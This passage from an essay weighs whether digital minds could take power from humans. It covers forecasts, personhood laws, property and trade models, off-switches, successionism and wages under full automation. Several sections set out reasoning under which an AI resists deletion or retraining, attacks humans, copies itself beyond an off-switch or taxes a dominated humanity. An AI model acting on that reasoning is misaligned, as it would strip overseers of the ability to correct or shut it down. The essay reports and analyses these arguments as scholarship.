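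The best evidence on how people might respond is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey that collected forecasts from 67 people in February and March 2025. Participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined digital minds more narrowly than is usual in this debate, counting only computer systems that have subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for well-being and suffering. The median participant gave a 40% chance that such minds would exist by 2040 and 65% by 2100.

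For the questions about public opinion, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to describe the world ten years later. About 50 of the 67 answered. Their median forecasts were:

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Citizens who want them to have basic protection from harm | 50% |
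| Citizens who want them to have civil rights as well | 30% |

Only a tenth of participants expected most citizens to support civil rights for digital minds. The question's example of a civil right was self-ownership, so support for giving digital minds the vote might be lower still. If these forecasts are right, digital minds are unlikely to win political power within ten years by persuading the public, although a court could rule in their favour without majority public support.

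Even so, the participants' median estimate was a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently demand civil rights, though 10,000 could be a tiny fraction of the total. Their median forecasts were that digital minds' combined capacity for well-being and suffering would match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, and that of a trillion humans within ten. Growing from a billion to a trillion in five years means doubling about every six months, twice as fast as in the voting example. These forecasts are for total capacity, not the number of minds. A few participants expected much slower growth, which raised the average time to reach a trillion to about 500 years. Most participants also doubted that super-beneficiaries, which the survey defined as minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity, would make up much of the total in the first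 decade.

These figures are informed guesses about a situation nobody has seen. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Such people might also overestimate how many others will come to agree with them.

### Why it might not happen

Digital minds might never become rich, because competition among copies could hold their wages near their running costs, as it does for Hanson's ems. An employer could break a strike by making copies that did not want to join it. This is a strong reason to doubt that digital minds would get rich from wages, but their poverty would protect people less than it seems to. Human workers would still have to compete with those low wages. Poor digital minds would also have a better claim to public support than rich ones, and their votes would count just as much. Some digital minds could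 escape the competition, for example by owning shares or having a legal right to stop others from copying them.

People may also refuse to grant digital minds rights. Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, legislators in both states seem to have thought that extending personhood beyond humans would dilute human rights. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with such bans. According to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026), Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel is proposing another, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Religious leaders may reinforce this resistance. The Economist notes that Pope Leo said in an encyclical that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy or pain.

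These laws show that it is politically possible to refuse personhood to digital minds, at least while no one yet has to turn away a digital friend or colleague who is asking for protection. Liebman (2026) studied the debates behind the statutes and concludes that personhood is an indeterminate and political concept, which suggests that later legislators could define it differently.

Digital minds could also be given some rights but not others. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that humans would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This would prevent digital minds from outvoting people, but not from using wealth to influence politics, as corporations already do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people rights to hold property, make contracts and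 sue humans, since these could prevent terrible injustices, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

Finally, companies may prefer to build willing servants, which would be more profitable than workers who expect pay and can resign. But a servant that asks for nothing may still have interests, and some people would demand rights on its behalf. Making a mind willing could also wrong it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that emulates a human brain, then confines the emulation, watches it and modifies its goals to make it safe. They argue that treating any being that merits moral consideration this way is probably deeply wrong, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the problem.

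Shulman and Bostrom are less troubled by designing what a mind wants, because a programmer has to give it some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. A well-designed mind also might have no buried desires for the chosen ones to suppress. If they are right, most digital minds could be willing servants. But nearly every developer would have to design minds this way, or the law would have to stop other minds from multiplying. If a single self-determining mind had the right to copy itself and could afford the hardware, and its copies doubled every year, they would outnumber today's human population in 33 years.

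## The view that law, trade and slow institutions would protect people

Some people who expect very capable AI do not expect humans to lose power to it. Some writers think organisations will change too slowly for that to happen. Others think digital minds would need the same property law that protects human owners, or would gain more by trading with people than by fighting them.

### Slow institutions

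Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". Electricity illustrates the delay they expect. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that American factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

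The same could happen in medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each one still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore such bottlenecks because both groups assume a superintelligence would remove them. They also disagree with people who want to keep every profession and rule as it is. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that the most neglected defence against AI's risks is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

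Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This matters because the fastest forecasts rest on the assumption that AI will soon automate AI research and so speed up its own progress. They take that possibility seriously and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

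If they are right, people would have more time to change the law, though they might not use it and it might not be enough. Slow change also doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Many of the bottlenecks are people, such as regulators who read trial data or managers who refuse to approve a new system. If AI took over their jobs, much of the delay would disappear, and a company run by AI from the start would have no old habits to change. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to remove some bottlenecks, for example by speeding up drug testing. That is sensible for drugs, but reformers would need to distinguish delays that hold back a cure from delays that keep a decision in human hands.

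### Shared property law

The retired humans in Hanson's scenario live off their investments. Hanson argues that ems would let them because ems would also save, lend and sign contracts, and would rely on the same courts and banks as human owners. If ems seized human property, every em with savings would have reason to worry about being next. On this view, whether digital minds keep the law matters more than whether they share human values. Retired people today also do little paid work and own a lot, and younger workers mostly leave their savings alone. But workers expect to retire one day, whereas ems would not expect to become human.

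A state can protect most owners while robbing one group, which weakens this argument. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Trade suffered, much as Hanson's argument would predict. Foreign merchants could not recover loans once the Inquisition had jailed a borrower, so they became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese. The seizures continued anyway, because the king and nobles could do little to stop the Church.

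Bostrom and Shulman raise a different objection, which is about speed. If wars, revolutions and confiscations kept happening at their usual intervals, but on digital rather than human timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose that an upheaval threatens property once a century, and that digital minds live a thousand times faster than people. There would then be one about every five weeks, and 400 in the 40 years that a middle-aged investor might have left. If human property had a 99% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all of them would be

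0.99^400 ≈ 1.8%.

The chance would be 82% over the two years that Hanson's era might last, but people would still have to survive whatever came next.

Upheavals might not speed up this much, because physical tasks such as moving troops and building power stations take time. People could also survive partial losses if the economy grew as fast as Hanson expects. An investor whose wealth doubled every month could lose half of it every five weeks and still come out slightly ahead, but one who lost everything even once could not recover. Shared property law therefore protects people well against ordinary greed but poorly against revolutions, and Bostrom and Shulman conclude that people would need an exceptionally stable peace.

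Today's AI systems own nothing, so they have no savings for property law to protect. Hanson's argument would apply to them only if they could own property, which is part of what Salib and Goldstein propose.

### How rights could make trade pay better than conflict

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights, and the proposal does not depend on whether AI is conscious. It is meant to protect people from AI systems that have goals partly in conflict with theirs, can anticipate how people will react, and could win a fight with people but would not be certain to.

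Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to delete or retrain an AI that shares only some of its goals, because a better replacement would be worth more. The AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. "Attack" includes anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so for humans it includes shutting the AI down. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

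| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So it does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

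Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 for obeying and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. If they ignored it, it would attack. Humans also give something up by treating the AI well, so it has reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

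Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Suppose that an AI wants computing time for a project of its own, and people want a vaccine. Without courts, each side gains by cheating. A cheat gets 5 and the victim nothing, while an honest exchange gives each side 3. If the victim can sue, the cheat ends up with only 2, so honesty pays better. A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can happen again and again, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, and the game becomes:

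| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Once AI has these rights, each side does best by trading if the other trades, but still does best by attacking if the other attacks. The rights therefore make peace possible without ruling out war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest granting the rights early, while AI is still weak enough to control. People would then be giving up the chance to exploit it, and that sacrifice would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

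The amount of trust this takes depends on how much the trade is worth. If its total value to each side is *V*, and the AI thinks humans will attack with probability *p*, then it does better by trading only if

(1 − *p*)*V* > 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*).

When *V* is 5,001, the AI will attack if it thinks there is even a 0.1% chance of being attacked. When *V* is 6,000, which takes 2,000 exchanges, it will trade as long as it thinks that chance is below 50%. When *V* is 10,000, it will trade even if it thinks the chance is 83%.

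Trade also wins only if the players are patient enough. Salib and Goldstein write that if the players valued future gains less than present ones, it would generally just take more exchanges for trade to win. But if each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. A player who values each exchange 0.1% less than the last can never get more than 3,000 from trade. These figures are only illustrative, and the players would need less patience if thousands of exchanges took place every day. But an AI that expected trade with people to become worthless soon would have a reason to attack now.

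There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of studies of trade and war found about twice as many linking trade to peace as linking it to war. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Trade may also restrain the stronger side less as fighting gets easier. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney found in 1994 that white Americans more often took Native American land by force instead of negotiating for it once the United States had a standing army.

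### Trade could make AI stronger

Even fair trade could leave people with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of it, and their wealth grows by 30% a year because they reinvest almost everything, while human wealth grows by 5%. After 22 years people would be almost three times as rich as at the start, but AI systems would own more than half of all wealth. They could then buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves until they no longer needed to trade with people.

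Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously and would make AI's rights conditional on duties, such as disclosing how it uses its compute and improving itself only under human oversight. They would not give it a general right to privacy or to copy itself. They make no firm recommendation on voting, but note that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property without the vote.

They still think that rights would reduce the danger overall. In their model, conflict is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it, though the AI might be much stronger by then. That conclusion depends on the model being right. If people could control an AI for decades without giving it rights, letting it get rich would create an avoidable danger.

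The model also treats humanity as a single player. The company that owned the AI would lose most of what the AI earned, so it would probably fight the change in court and the legislature. Other people might lose their jobs to AI-run businesses even if humans as a whole gained.

### When the stronger side does not need a bargain

Salib and Goldstein give a simple example of why enemies make peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the total from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But suppose the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%. The AI can then expect 93.1% from war and humans 4.9%. Both sides would still prefer a peaceful deal, but it would leave people with only 4.9% to 6.9% of all resources.

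People could do better if AI wanted their work. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to do some jobs so that it could use its own resources on something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein think this could last a long time if AI's scarcest resource were computer chips, which people do not need to survive. If it were energy, supporting human workers would use up what the AI wanted most, and the AI would have an incentive to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

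Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about an AI too strong for any government to punish. Thompson, an economist, borrows an idea from Mancur Olson: a bandit who controls a territory permanently does better by taxing its people than by robbing them of everything, because ruined people produce little to take. Suppose that the AI can seize *S* at once, and then only *s* a year from a ruined population, or else collect a tax of *T* every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it will choose to tax when

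δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI will tax people as long as it values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient, because it does not age and can make backups. It might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people produce more.

In this model, a dominant AI never trades with people, because it gains more by taxing them. It decides how much to leave them, and leaves enough to keep them working. Thompson grants that the same reasoning would apply to slavery, where the AI would feed, educate and care for its slaves because healthy ones produce more. People would be dominated in Pettit's sense, however well they lived.

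Thompson's argument would also do little for the retired investors in Hanson's scenario. An AI that depends on human output has a reason to spare people who work, but it could take a pensioner's shares without losing any output. The AI may also be impatient, because a system that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to care about tax revenue in ten years.

Thompson thinks people might be safe even without a patient ruler. If several powerful AIs competed for human output, people could move to whichever took least, although this would fail if the AIs colluded, as copies with the same goals might. If an AI had only one chance to rob people, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on until it paid them in advance. Refusing would protect their future output, but not their land, houses and savings. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires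 an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

All of this assumes that the AI wants something people produce. An AI might need nothing from people but still harm them as a side effect, perhaps through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

### Rights and the off-switch

People would be in a much better position if they could still switch off a dangerous AI. Several prominent figures, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that giving AI rights would make this illegal. Alexander and Simon think the law could allow suspension even for an AI with a natural person's rights. They point out that switching an AI off need not destroy it. If the operator saves its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its current state, the AI can later continue where it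 stopped.

Suspension would therefore limit the AI's liberty but, unlike permanent deletion, would not violate its right to go on existing. It might even be easier to justify than locking up a person, since a prisoner experiences the detention and loses part of a limited life. The switch would be mandatory, with regular safety reviews. An AI that could not act morally or keep promises would probably not qualify as a person, so its rights would not prevent suspension.

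Alexander and Simon also think that an AI with rights might be easier to switch off, because it would have less reason to resist. This fits with Salib and Goldstein's argument, since an AI that expected to be switched back on would have more to gain from long-term trade. Salib and Goldstein add that even an unreliable off-switch would help keep the peace by making an attack riskier for the AI. But they count shutdown as an attack, and a long suspension could be almost as bad as deletion for an AI with urgent goals. Such an AI might cooperate only if it trusted people to switch it off rarely and to switch it back on afterwards.

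An off-switch that a court had permitted would do little good if the AI had already copied itself onto hardware that nobody else controlled. The authorities would also have to suspend a dangerous AI first and hold the hearing afterwards, as they sometimes do with quarantine. If they left it running while they waited a month for a ruling, and it thought a thousand times faster than a person, it would have the equivalent of 83 years to prepare.

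## The view that a mostly digital society could be a good outcome

A minority of philosophers and AI researchers think that a society made up mostly of digital minds could be better than a human one, and that people could reasonably welcome it. People who hope that trade, property law or an off-switch will protect humans assume that humans ought to keep their place, an assumption this minority does not share. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the minority's view "successionism", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as gradually gaining momentum. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. According to *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), Faggella reported that researchers from all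 the top Western AI labs attended. Opposition has grown too, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for a new humanism to stop the successionists from winning.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that humans should eventually arrange their own extinction so that digital minds can replace them. Shiller's "Future Beneficence Principle" holds that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who those generations will be. He argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible. Evolution shaped people to survive, not to be happy, so they age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly. Designers could leave these faults out of a digital mind.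 Because land, energy and raw materials are limited, at some point they would do more good supporting digital minds than people.

Shiller calls this "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species" but leaves open whether it is a duty. The proposal excludes force and suicide. People would keep the right to have children but would have fewer of them, and the last people would have their digital successors for company. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of 8 billion would fall below a million after 13 generations, or about 390 years.

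Shiller responds to the objection that imperfections give life depth by arguing that designers could include whichever ones do, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery. Medicine might improve people instead, but Shiller expects human bodies to be harder to repair than new minds are to design, and they would still need a lot of food and space. Shiller also concedes that if human existence adds valuable diversity, a few small communities would preserve it. The argument therefore supports a mostly digital society about as well as it supports human extinction.

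Total utilitarianism supports replacement more directly. It values an outcome by multiplying the number of beings by their average well-being. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion people with an average well-being of 50, or a trillion digital minds with an average of 10. The totals are 500 billion and 10 trillion, so by this measure the digital society is 20 times better, although its average member is much worse off than the average human. Shiller's thesis would not support this exchange, because it requires the new lives to be significantly better than human ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that people should give them everything and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful. They do not endorse this, and look for arrangements in which both populations flourish.

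### Whether the premises hold

Both arguments assume that the digital minds are conscious, that their lives are good, that what a mind runs on makes no moral difference, and that creating good lives counts as a benefit.

Shiller suggests that if artificial neurons did everything real ones do, the resulting creatures would act like people, and it would be hard to deny that they had feelings like people's too. Shiller does not try to prove that digital minds could be conscious. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) denies that such creatures would feel anything, based on idealism, the theory that reality is fundamentally mental. On this view, an AI without a metabolism would be a "philosophical zombie", which behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing. Replacing people with such AIs would then produce a society in which nobody is conscious. Idealism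 is contested, but no accepted test of consciousness could rule this outcome out.

A total utilitarian might favor a mostly digital society even without knowing whether digital minds are conscious. If they would get 100 times as much well-being from the same resources, and there is a 10% chance that they are conscious, the expected total is ten times the human one. But there is also a 90% chance of losing everything. This looks reckless, especially since a society that might last for millions of years would lose little by first spending a century finding out whether its members would be conscious.

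Whether digital lives would be good depends on who designs them and under what pressure. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that the world's dominant culture is drifting into dysfunction because it faces too little competition, and that large, fast-growing populations of digital minds would restore it. Hanson writes that "We should want all of our descendants to thrive and fulfill their potentials," and likens keeping digital minds under tight control to slavery. But competition favours whatever survives and spreads. Shiller blames the same process for the faults in human lives, so the society Hanson hopes for could reproduce the problems Shiller wants to remove by design. If owners often deleted digital minds to make room for newer ones, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, many of those minds would also die very young relative to how long they could have lived.

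It is also hard to say what makes a life good. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a critical essay, imagines an enthusiast who asks what someone likes about forests, then offers plastic plants and drones that have more of each quality the person names. Happiness and love are harder to specify than forests, so a replacement for them could leave out more of what matters. One reader replied by describing a better forest, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, fruit and nuts to pick, and no mosquitoes. The reader is right that the example does not rule out improvement, but it counts heavily against any plan to maximise a single quantity such as pleasure or intelligence.

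Shulman and Bostrom state the third premise precisely, using earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under a companion principle, how they came into existence does not affect their moral status either. Substrate non-discrimination is hard to reject for a faithful emulation. Someone who discovered that an old friend had a silicon brain but the same feelings as ever would have no good reason to care less about the friend. But the principle does not show that any particular AI is conscious, and most AI systems function very differently from people. It also makes a digital mind's moral claims equal to a human's, not stronger, so it is not by itself a reason to replace anyone.

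The fourth premise is the most disputed. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If duties concern only those who exist, nobody has a duty to create digital minds, however happy they would be, and it would be wrong to create them if they harmed existing people. Shiller responds with the example of climate change. Burning fossil fuels affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 200 years will owe their existence partly to today's emissions and cannot complain that the emissions made them worse off. Most people still think it wrong to leave them a ruined planet. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose a much worse future for a small gain, there must also be a reason to choose a much better one at a small sacrifice.

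Shulman and Bostrom agree that most people would reject a strict version of Narveson's view because of what it implies about the climate. Milder versions give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. On another version, there is a strong reason to avoid creating miserable lives but none to create happy ones, so creating a trillion new minds would be a large risk with little benefit to offset it. A view centred on existing people could even favour a digital society if they could upload themselves into it. Torres doubts that they could, arguing that if someone made two copies of an uploaded mind and one of them died, the original person would have to be both alive and dead.

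Shiller seems right that the welfare of future generations matters whoever they turn out to be. The weaker point is the condition that replacement must do comparatively little harm to existing people. Shiller judges this harm mainly by whether the last humans would be comfortable. Many people would consider the end of their families and way of life a very great loss, even if they never felt lonely.

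### Digital minds as descendants

The loss might seem smaller if digital minds were humanity's descendants. Hanson makes this case in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), whose title comes from an idea of the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. He compares AIs to people who settle in space, who might eventually become very unlike people on Earth but whom nobody today has a general reason to be hostile to. "AIs are our descendants who expand out into mind-space", he writes. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could also make human lives more meaningful, because human-like lives would continue after people died.

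Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced humans is inevitable (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). He argues that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He accepts that an inevitable outcome can still be bad, but thinks "we should be proud that we are giving rise to this great transition". In his view, people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring or as strangers.

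Patel replied that kinship with our successors is a weak reason to welcome them. The Nazis were human, and we would not want to hand power to a generation of them. This is a good answer, because parents care how their children turn out as well as whether they have any. Patel would try to give AI good values, as parents try to do for their children without first agreeing on which morality is true.

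Torres, a philosopher and historian, objects to the language of descent. If *Homo sapiens* died out but left digital successors, some writers would say that "humanity" had survived. Torres calls the death of the species "terminal extinction" and its death without successors "final extinction". Torres accuses successionists of seeming to oppose both when they oppose only the second. The accusation doesn't fit Shiller, who openly recommends extinction.

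### Agar's case against creating beings with stronger claims

Someone could accept that digital minds would matter enormously and still refuse to make them. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, are possible, and that people should avoid risking their creation. A post-person differs from a super-beneficiary because its interests would count for more than a human's even if it gained no more than a human would. Agar fears that post-persons could be justified in sacrificing people for their own benefit, much as researchers already sacrifice mice to develop medicines for people.

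The philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that any moral status ranks above personhood. If he is right, the danger Agar describes disappears, but super-beneficiaries could still have the strongest claim to scarce resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the same reasoning applies to super-beneficiaries, because people can avoid an obligation to give them nearly everything by not creating them.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but not that creating them must be wrong. If post-persons cured ageing, for example, this might compensate the people who had lost status and leave them better off overall. If only the post-persons gained, their gains might outweigh those losses, but the people who had lost status would get nothing in return. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) objects that Agar's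 argument favours ordinary persons. But Agar is advising people about beings who do not exist yet, so whether this is a bias depends on the fourth premise, that creating good lives counts as a benefit.

### How the change comes about

Two histories could lead to the same digital society. In one, people choose over several centuries to have fewer children, and digital minds gradually use the land they leave. In the other, AI-run companies outbid families for farmland, and people stop having children because they cannot feed them. Even if total well-being were equally high in the end, the second history would wrong a great many people. Shulman and Bostrom note that, under many moral theories, it is generous to give away one's own possessions but forbidden to take other people's.

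Shiller's argument covers only the first history, so it does not justify gradual disempowerment or a digital majority that votes to cut human incomes. Even a purely voluntary change might not lead to extinction, because some people would keep having large families. Hanson mentions that the Amish have long doubled in number every two decades. At that rate, a community of a million people would reach 8 billion in 260 years, if it had enough room. Without limits on births, voluntary change would lead at most to humans sharing society with a much larger digital population.

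Sutton also wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, since people don't really consent to something they cannot refuse. And if humanity has no unified point of view, as Sutton says, nobody can consent on behalf of the whole species.

### Consent that AI produced

Suppose most people agreed to hand over power after decades of advice and companionship from AI. *Alignment and succession* considers the argument that if people kept choosing what AI gave them, it must be better for them. The essay compares this to fentanyl. Someone forced to take enough of it might keep choosing it, but that is no reason to start. A reader asked why a person who expects to be convinced in 50 years, without trickery or addiction, should not change their mind now. But nobody can yet tell whether the persuasion will be free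 of trickery.

Approval is evidence that a handover is good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. In terms of odds,

odds after approval = odds before × P(approval if good) / P(approval if bad).

If AI advisers had a 90% chance of winning a referendum on the handover whether it was good or bad, a yes vote would be no evidence that it was good. If they had a 90% chance when the handover was good but only 30% when it was bad, a yes vote would triple the odds that it was good.

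Consent also gives permission, and people can validly agree to something unwise. AI persuasion does not automatically invalidate consent, since people often change their minds because of other people's arguments. But the persuasion has to work through their judgement, and they need a real chance to refuse. They should also be able to change their minds later, which extinction would prevent.

Society may become mostly digital without people ever voting on it. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, fears that people will gradually get used to AI, as it writes students' essays and keeps lonely people company, until being replaced by it no longer seems strange. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, examines why successionist ideas might spread whether or not they are true. Growing support for them is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

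The new minds' approval would be even weaker evidence if someone had designed them to approve, though their contentment could still matter because it might make their lives go better. Shulman and Bostrom defend designing what minds want on the grounds that programmers have to choose some preferences anyway. That argument would apply to minds built to support human rights and privileges, but a company could also use it to defend building minds that wanted humans to disappear. In both cases the designer would have chosen the minds' answer in advance, and the minds could not consent on behalf of the people whose land or power they would receive.

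## Would people still earn a living?

Several of these views depend on what would happen to wages and the labour share once machines could do every kind of work. Wages can rise while the labour share falls. If the economy grew a hundredfold while real wages only doubled, the labour share would fall from 60% to 1.2%. People would lose nearly all their economic weight but still earn a living. Wages could also fall, perhaps below what it costs to stay alive. Economists have built models in which wages rise and others in which they fall, and the outcome depends largely on whether anything besides compute and human labour is scarce.

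### Wages when only compute is scarce

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out the long-run result under two premises. The first is that we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers, given enough compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. The second is that compute keeps growing without limit.

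The model divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods and keeping order, must increase for the economy to keep growing. If it stayed fixed while everything else grew, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and customer support, could stay at its present level without holding up growth or becoming extremely expensive.

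Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people drove lorries. The number of drivers would stay roughly fixed while factories made more and more goods, so drivers' pay would rise until it was worth using computers to drive instead, however much compute that took. The same would happen with every other bottleneck.

After that, people and computers no longer need each other. Today they mostly multiply each other's output, as when a faster computer lets an engineer test more designs. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, their contributions simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

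output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*).

Here *Q* is the total amount of compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. More compute raises output but not what a worker contributes.

A worker's wage is then *A* times the compute that would replace that worker. If renting the compute to do an hour of bookkeeping costs $20, no employer will pay a human bookkeeper more than $20 an hour. The wage should not fall much below $20 either, because each hour the bookkeeper works frees $20 worth of compute for something else. People in supplementary jobs that computers have not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would switch to computers.

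The labour share is at most *H* / (*Q* + *H*), so it falls towards zero as *Q* grows and *H* stays roughly constant. If each of 8 billion people does the equivalent of 10^16 operations a second, which is towards the low end of the estimates Restrepo uses for the human brain, *H* is 8 × 10^25. If total compute then reached 10^28, wages could make up at most about 0.8% of income.

That much compute is ten million times Restrepo's early-2023 figure for the world's computers, 10^21 operations a second. If compute doubled every year, it would grow that much in about 23 years. The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain, so at 10^18 operations a second per person, human work would still be 44% of the total, though another hundredfold increase in compute would bring it down to 0.8%. No one knows whether replacing a worker would take as much compute as a brain does. Better algorithms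 might need far less, in which case the labour share would collapse sooner.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, although particular workers could lose. If a tenth of the workforce moved to a region without AI and produced everything the old way, they would make a tenth of the old output. If those workers were earning less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, and in a competitive market, any change that raised output would already have happened.

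In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all, but people today would start from partial automation, and their wages may already include gains that they could lose. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to change the rules so that workers no longer got the market value of what they produced.

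The response also questions whether compute will keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Chips of the kind used for AI have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. But algorithms have limits too. If progress in both chips and algorithms slowed, people could remain cheaper than machines for decades at tasks machines could technically do. This would postpone Restrepo's result, perhaps indefinitely if compute stopped growing.

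### Wages when land or energy is scarce

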